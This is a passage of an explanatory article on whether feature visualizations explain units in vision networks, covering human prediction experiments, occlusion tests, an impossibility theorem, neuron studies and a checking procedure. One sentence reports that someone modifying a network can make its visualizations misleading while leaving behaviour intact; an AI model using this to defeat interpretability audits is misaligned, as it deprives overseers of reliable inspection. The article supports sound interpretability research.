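The subtraction matters because people can sometimes predict a network's behaviour from common sense. If they are right 60% of the time without the explanation, one that raises that to 67% has a utility of only 7 percentage points.

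### Predicting which photograph activates a unit

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether people could predict the activations of channels in the middle layers of GoogLeNet. Ten people took part in the first experiment and 23 in the second. Each trial concerned one channel and went as follows:

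1. The participant saw nine reference images that activated the channel strongly and nine that activated it as little as possible. These were either photographs or synthetic images made with the method from *Feature Visualization*.
2. Two new photographs appeared between them, one from the top of the channel's range of activations and one from the bottom.
3. The participant chose the photograph that they thought activated the channel more, and said how confident they were.

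The second experiment also tried fewer reference images. Guessing would give 50%.

| Reference images | Accuracy with photographs | Accuracy with synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak, first experiment | 92% | 82% |
| Nine strong and nine weak, second experiment | 91% | 72% |
| One strong image only, second experiment | 73% | 64% |

Without reference images, participants were close to chance. In the first experiment, synthetic images therefore raised accuracy by roughly 30 percentage points, a substantial gain, but photographs raised it by roughly 40. If participants either knew the answer or guessed, 82% accuracy with synthetic images means that they knew it on 64% of trials, and 92% with photographs means that they knew it on 84%. Participants were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster.

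Experience with neural networks made no significant difference. Choosing channels at random rather than selecting especially clear examples also made little difference, although a test with ten people could easily miss a modest effect. This somewhat eases the worry that published visualizations show only the best cases.

One objection is that the test favours photographs, since participants judged photographs and could look for a direct resemblance. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose of explaining a network is mainly to understand its behaviour on natural images. That is a good reply for data like the network's training set, but a weaker one for a unit that responds to something the dataset hardly contains. Optimisation might reveal what no photograph shows about such a unit, but the experiment did not cover these cases.

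The researchers also made the task as easy as they could by taking the two photographs from opposite ends of the channel's activation range. They intended the results as an upper bound on how much the images help.

### Do synthetic images reveal causes?

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tests the claim that optimised images distinguish what causes a unit to respond from what merely correlates with its response. If people can learn these causes from the images, they should be able to predict how the response changes when part of a photograph is hidden.

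The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a channel in GoogLeNet and covered a square of 90×90 pixels with its average colour. They tried every position and kept the two versions with the lowest and highest activation. Participants saw nine reference images and then chose which version activated the channel more. For a channel that responds to dogs' eyes, for example, they should choose the version in which the eyes are still visible.

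The researchers recruited 323 people online and showed each of them only one type of reference image. One type was photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch, and another was a mix of photographs and synthetic images. The researchers also calculated how well some simple rules would do without reference images.

| Help available | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reference images | 60% |
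| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs or a mixture | 66% to 67% |
| Rule: keep the main object visible | 63% |
| Rule: cover the area with less variation | 63% |

Every type of reference image helped a little, but synthetic images did not help significantly more than the others. Always keeping the main object visible would have produced more than a third of the improvement from 60% to 67%, even for people who knew nothing about the channel. Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the low scores, since the two researchers who designed the task scored only 1 to 6 points higher.

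Participants also often disagreed with one another. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and found values of up to 0.40. If two people each choose the left image half the time, they agree on 50% of trials by chance, so a kappa of 0.40 means they agree on 70%. Agreement was relatively low among people who saw synthetic images, so different people drew different conclusions from the same picture.

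The result shows that, in practice, people gain little from whatever causal information the synthetic images contain. It does not prove that the images lack this information, because a fixed square can cover the important feature only roughly and the study used a small sample of channels from one network. Later methods may do better, as MACO did on class units and VITAL did on inner units in tests with the same format.

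### Other networks and less extreme photographs

Most work on feature visualization used GoogLeNet, so its results might not apply to newer networks. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the first task, in which people choose between two photographs, with 767 units from nine networks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million captioned images. At least 63 people completed the test for each network, and about 76,000 responses passed the quality checks.

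Photographs helped more than synthetic images for every network. With photographs as references, accuracy was around 80%, and neither larger networks nor larger datasets made units easier to understand. ConvNeXt and the vision transformer did worse than GoogLeNet. With synthetic images, accuracy tended to be lower for networks that were better classifiers. Some of that decline might come from the method used to generate the images, which researchers had tuned for GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term for each network, but kept the rest of the procedure the same.

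Their most damaging result came from a small change to the task. For two versions of ResNet-50, they replaced the most extreme photographs with slightly less extreme ones that still activated the unit more strongly than about 99% of the dataset did. Accuracy fell close to chance with synthetic images and also dropped sharply with photographs.

A visualization may therefore describe only a tiny part of a unit's normal range. This would matter less if moderate activations came from weaker versions of the same pattern, as they do for GoogLeNet's curve neurons. Zimmermann and colleagues found no separate peak of extreme activations that would suggest a sudden change in behaviour, but people still couldn't apply what they had learned to photographs with less extreme activations. Many neurons also respond to a mixture of unrelated things, and those that produce weaker responses may not appear in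 the visualization.

Tests like these are too expensive to run on a whole network. The same researchers estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would require more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduced an automatic measure that correlates well with the existing human results. It can help researchers decide which units to examine more closely.

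### Comparing how a network processes visualizations and photographs

The human experiments test what people learn from a visualization, whereas *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the network processes visualizations in the same way as photographs. If a visualization of "cat" shows how the network recognizes cats, it should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats do, not just the final "cat" unit.

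They used class units in the last layer of GoogLeNet, because researchers already know what those units should respond to. For every layer, they compared three kinds of pairs:

- Two photographs of the same class, such as two cats, which gives the highest similarity that they could reasonably expect.
- Two photographs of different classes, such as a cat and an aeroplane, which gives a baseline for unrelated images.
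- A photograph and a visualization of the same class.

To compare two images, they ranked a layer's activations for each one and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. They then rescaled the results:

score = (r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

Here r_vis is the average correlation between visualizations and photographs of the same class, r_same is the average between photographs of the same class, and r_diff is the average between photographs of different classes. Suppose that in some layer r_same is 0.50, r_diff is 0.30 and r_vis is 0.32. The score is then 0.02/0.20 = 0.1, so the visualizations are only slightly closer to photographs of their own class than photographs of other classes are.

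The actual scores were close to zero in the first two thirds of GoogLeNet's layers, meaning that a visualization of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza was. The scores rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures showed the same pattern.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. They accept that a visualization may differ from photographs in its edges and colours, which affect the early layers. But the low scores continued into layers that *Feature Visualization* describes as detecting parts of objects, where a visualization of a cat should have much in common with a photograph of one.

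This conclusion may be somewhat too strong. The correlation is computed over all of a layer's activations, including many that respond to the background or have little influence on the class score. A picture could contain the paws and whiskers that raise the "cat" score and still have a low correlation because it lacks a sofa and a floor and has many more paws than a real cat. Comparing only the activations that contribute to the class score would be a fairer test of whether the picture shows the right evidence. The published result also covers only one network and one visualization method.

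Geirhos and colleagues treat passing the check as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a method. VITAL's objective gives it an advantage on such a test, and its published comparison of activations has the same limitation.

### What the best image can reveal about a function

Better optimisation might produce images that pass every check. Geirhos and colleagues asked what a visualization could guarantee even then, and proved that for most kinds of function the answer is almost nothing. Their argument makes these assumptions:

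- The unit is a function f that takes an image with pixel values between 0 and 1 and gives an activation between 0 and 1.
- The visualization is perfect. It consists of the image with the highest possible activation, the image with the lowest, and both activations.
- The user can apply any rule D to turn this information into a prediction of f(x) for every other image x.
- The user may also know what general kind of function f is, for example that it is a neural network.

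One simple rule is always to predict the midpoint between the highest and lowest activations. If these are 1 and 0, the prediction is 0.5 and is never wrong by more than 0.5. The theorem states that no rule can guarantee a smaller error. For any rule D and any function f, there is another function f′ of the same kind that has exactly the same visualization but satisfies

max over x of |f′(x) − D(x)| ≥ (f′_max − f′_min)/2

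where D(x) is the prediction that the rule makes from the shared visualization.

Two units can have identical visualizations but respond very differently to the same image. Suppose an image has a single pixel. One unit's activation rises from 0 to 0.99 as the pixel goes from 0 to 0.01, then rises slowly to 1. Another unit's activation rises slowly from 0 to 0.01 as the pixel goes from 0 to 0.99, then rises quickly to 1. Both have their lowest activation at 0 and their highest at 1, so their visualizations are identical. At a pixel value of 0.5, their activations are about 0.995 and 0.005. Any prediction from the visualization must therefore be wrong by at least 0.49 for one of them, and steeper rises bring this minimum error as close to 0.5 as we like.

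The theorem holds for arbitrary functions, neural networks, neural networks trained to minimise their error on a dataset, functions made of flat pieces joined together, and increasing functions. A second theorem covers an easier task, in which the user only has to say whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Even here, success is impossible to guarantee for any of these kinds of function, or for convex functions.

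Even if we know that a unit is a plain weighted sum of two or more pixels, the image that activates it most shows only which weights are positive, not how large they are. For example, if pixel values range from 0 to 1, 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ are both lowest at (0, 0) and highest at (1, 1). At (1, 0), however, the first equals 0.9 and the second equals 0.1.

The theorem's result for weighted sums depends on the assumption that each pixel has its own range. If the image instead has a fixed norm, as in the four-pixel example, the best image is a rescaled copy of the weights, so the image and its activation together determine the unit. Changing the limit on the image would not help visualizations of deep networks in the same way, because those networks are far from being weighted sums.

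Geirhos and colleagues found guarantees only for constant functions, for weighted sums with a single input, and partly for functions that change slowly. If an activation can change by at most L per unit of distance between images, and its maximum is 1, every image within a distance of 0.5/L of the image that reaches the maximum has an activation of at least 0.5. This is useful only if L is small, and adversarial examples suggest that L is large in ordinary networks. A robust network should have a smaller L and therefore be easier to understand. Consistent with this, Zimmermann and colleagues found in 2023 that synthetic images helped people substantially more with a robust ResNet-50 than with the ordinary version, although photographs helped more than synthetic images with both networks.

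The theorem concerns the worst case, so it shows only that some function of the same kind would mislead the user. Visualizations of trained networks may be much more reliable, and the 82% accuracy in Borowski and colleagues' first experiment would be hard to explain if visualizations carried no information about other images. The theorem also assumes that the user has only the best and worst images. A user who also measures activations on many photographs can use them to distinguish two functions. A visualization therefore needs such measurements to support it, however good it looks.

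### What defenders and critics agree on

People who use feature visualization could fairly object that much of this criticism concerns a claim they never made. *Feature Visualization* states that the method alone will never give a completely satisfactory understanding, and presents it as one tool to combine with others. The paper also uses photographs to check and correct its interpretations of synthetic images.

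Geirhos and colleagues, who criticise the method, still consider visualizations useful for analysing what happens inside a network. They recommend using visualizations to explore and form ideas rather than confirm them, and always alongside other evidence such as dataset examples. They also advise against relying on visualizations to audit a network that someone else has trained, because anyone able to modify a network can make its visualizations misleading while barely changing how it handles photographs.

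The two sides disagree more about how much an unchecked visualization shows. *Feature Visualization* relies on optimisation to reveal causes, but the occlusion experiment found no sign that people understand causes better from synthetic images than from photographs. That is evidence against preferring synthetic images as a general explanation, although they can still suggest something nobody would have thought to look for in a dataset.

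### Testing synthetic images on animals' neurons

Neuroscientists have tested synthetic images on real neurons, where it is not obvious even whether an image activates its target. Researchers can't backpropagate through an animal's brain, so they usually optimise an image for a model of a neuron and then show the image to the animal. If the image contains only patterns that exploit weaknesses in the model, the real neuron should not respond strongly.

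In *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, Bashivan and colleagues (2019) used a model of V4, an area in the middle of the monkey visual system, to create images intended to put whole groups of recording sites there into a chosen state. According to MIT News, the group builds its models from artificial networks trained on more than a million labelled images. Controlling a group is harder than activating one site, because neighbouring sites often respond to the same part of the image, so a change meant for one can easily affect the others. The researchers report more independent control than anyone had achieved before, even over sites that responded to overlapping parts of the image, but say the method is not yet perfect.

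Walker and colleagues tested synthetic images on mice in 2019 with a procedure called an inception loop. A later study, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, uses the same procedure:

1. Show awake mice 5,100 natural images and record the activity of thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex.
2. Train convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response to any image.
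3. Use the trained networks to synthesise new images.
4. Show these images to the same neurons and compare their responses with the predictions.

The last step uses the visualization to make a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. The study uses this step to find how an image can change without affecting a neuron's response, which a single best image could not show.

Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, searched the images a generator network could produce for ones that strongly activated neurons in the monkey inferotemporal cortex, a later visual area. They tested the images on the neurons themselves, without using a model of them. A genetic algorithm kept the input codes of the images that made a neuron fire most, combined and altered them, and tried the results on the same neuron. The final images activated neurons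 more than large numbers of natural images did. More importantly for explanation, a new image's similarity to these evolved images predicted how the neuron would respond to it.

These experiments are strong evidence that optimised images can contain patterns that drive a neuron, but weaker evidence that anyone understands the neuron. A model can predict and control a neuron accurately without giving anyone a simple description of what the neuron detects. A researcher on the V4 study told MIT News that the team's models were already useful whether or not people understood how they worked.

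Such a description may not exist. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* reports that most neurons in the visual cortex respond strongly to images with little or no connection in meaning. A single neuron might respond to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. This resembles the mixed responses of neurons in artificial networks, although the study suggests that these images might all share smaller visual features that aren't obvious to people.

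### Changing a feature and reconstructing the image

In an artificial network, researchers can change the unit itself as well as the image. *From Activation to Intervention*, the study from November 2026 that explains sparse autoencoder features through reconstructed photographs, works this way. A vision transformer represents each patch of a photograph as a vector h. The autoencoder gives feature k an activation z_k on that patch, and its decoder has a direction w_k that the feature adds to the vector. To multiply the feature's activation by γ, the program replaces h with

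h′ = h + (γ − 1) · z_k · w_k

For example, if h = (2, 1), z_k = 3 and w_k = (0.6, 0.8), doubling the activation gives (3.8, 3.4) and removing the feature gives (0.2, −1.4). The program adds only the difference to the original vector, because replacing the whole vector with the autoencoder's version would also introduce the autoencoder's errors.

The method changes only the patches where the feature is most active, enough to cover at least 80% of the feature's total activation. A separately trained decoder then turns the altered vectors into an image. In one example, photographs suggested that a feature was related to birds' pale tail feathers, but it could also have concerned the tail's position or whether the bird was flying. Strengthening the feature made the tail whiter, which suggested that the feature responded to colour.

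To test how informative the reconstructions are, the study used 1,000 features for each dataset and network, and five pairs of new photographs for each feature. The photographs in a pair were similar overall but activated the feature very differently. The AI model GPT-5.6-Terra received some evidence about the feature and had to choose the photograph that activated it more. The table gives the model's accuracy, where chance is 50%, for DINOv3 features on two sets of bird photographs, one set of car photographs, and ImageNet.

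| Evidence about the feature | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 59.0% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Photographs with high activations | 66.3% | 64.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| The same, with reconstructions | 68.2% | 65.4% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| Photographs with high and low activations | 73.0% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| The same, with reconstructions | 74.8% | 71.4% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

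Reconstructions helped on birds and cars, where small details matter, but slightly reduced accuracy on ImageNet. Weakly activating photographs helped much more. Adding them to the strongly activating ones raised accuracy by 2.2 to 6.7 points, while adding reconstructions to both kinds of photograph changed it by −0.7 to 1.8 points. For SigLIP 2, another vision model, reconstructions raised accuracy on all four datasets, but by at most 1.6 points. Borowski and colleagues had also found that people did better when shown weakly activating images as well as strongly activating ones.

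The judge was an AI model, so these scores don't show how much people would learn. The intervention is also imprecise. For the features of individual patches in the table, it changed the feature in the intended direction in only 64.4% of cases. The decoder learned from real images and may add or leave out details, so a reconstructed picture still has to be run back through the network to check whether the feature changed.

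Features that describe the whole image responded more reliably. The decoder can't draw these directly, so the program uses gradients to find the patch features that influence them and changes a weighted combination of those patch features. This moved the target feature in the intended direction in 87.0% of cases. Following the raw gradient instead worked only for very small changes. Larger changes made the whole picture collapse while the target's response declined. Even a direct intervention can therefore produce artefacts like those of ordinary feature visualization.

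### A checking procedure

The experiments suggest a sequence of checks that anyone can apply before using a picture to explain a unit.

1. **Optimise from several random starts.** Use at least five, with the same settings, and record the activation of each result beside those of the strongest photographs. Content that appears every time is a candidate for what the unit detects, though it could also come from the regulariser or the prior. Content that appears only sometimes is either unnecessary or one of several things that activate the unit.
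2. **Look at photographs from several activation levels.** Include the strongest examples, some from around the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles, and some that hardly activate the unit. If the proposed description fits only the strongest examples, it should say so.
3. **Predict activations on held-out photographs.** Write the description down first, then use it to choose the more strongly activating photograph in pairs that look similar overall. Compare the accuracy with that of people who have no explanation and people who have seen only photographs. Small tests can mislead here. A difference between 60% and 67% is twice its standard error only with about 380 independent answers in each group.
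4. **Intervene.** Remove the supposed cause from photographs that activate the unit, add it to others, and measure the activation each time. Change something else of similar size as a control. For a feature inside the network, change its activation, reconstruct the image, and run the result through the network again.

A researcher could apply the checks together to the GoogLeNet unit that first seemed to detect dogs' heads and later fur texture. The researcher could compare the unit's activations on held-out close-ups of fur that show no head and held-out photographs of smooth-furred dogs whose heads are clearly visible. The close-ups should produce higher activations if the unit detects fur, and lower ones if it detects heads. The researcher could then blur the fur on a dog's head in one copy of a photograph, keeping the head's outline, and cover the eyes in another copy, leaving the fur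 intact. If the unit mainly detects fur, blurring should lower its activation much more than covering the eyes.
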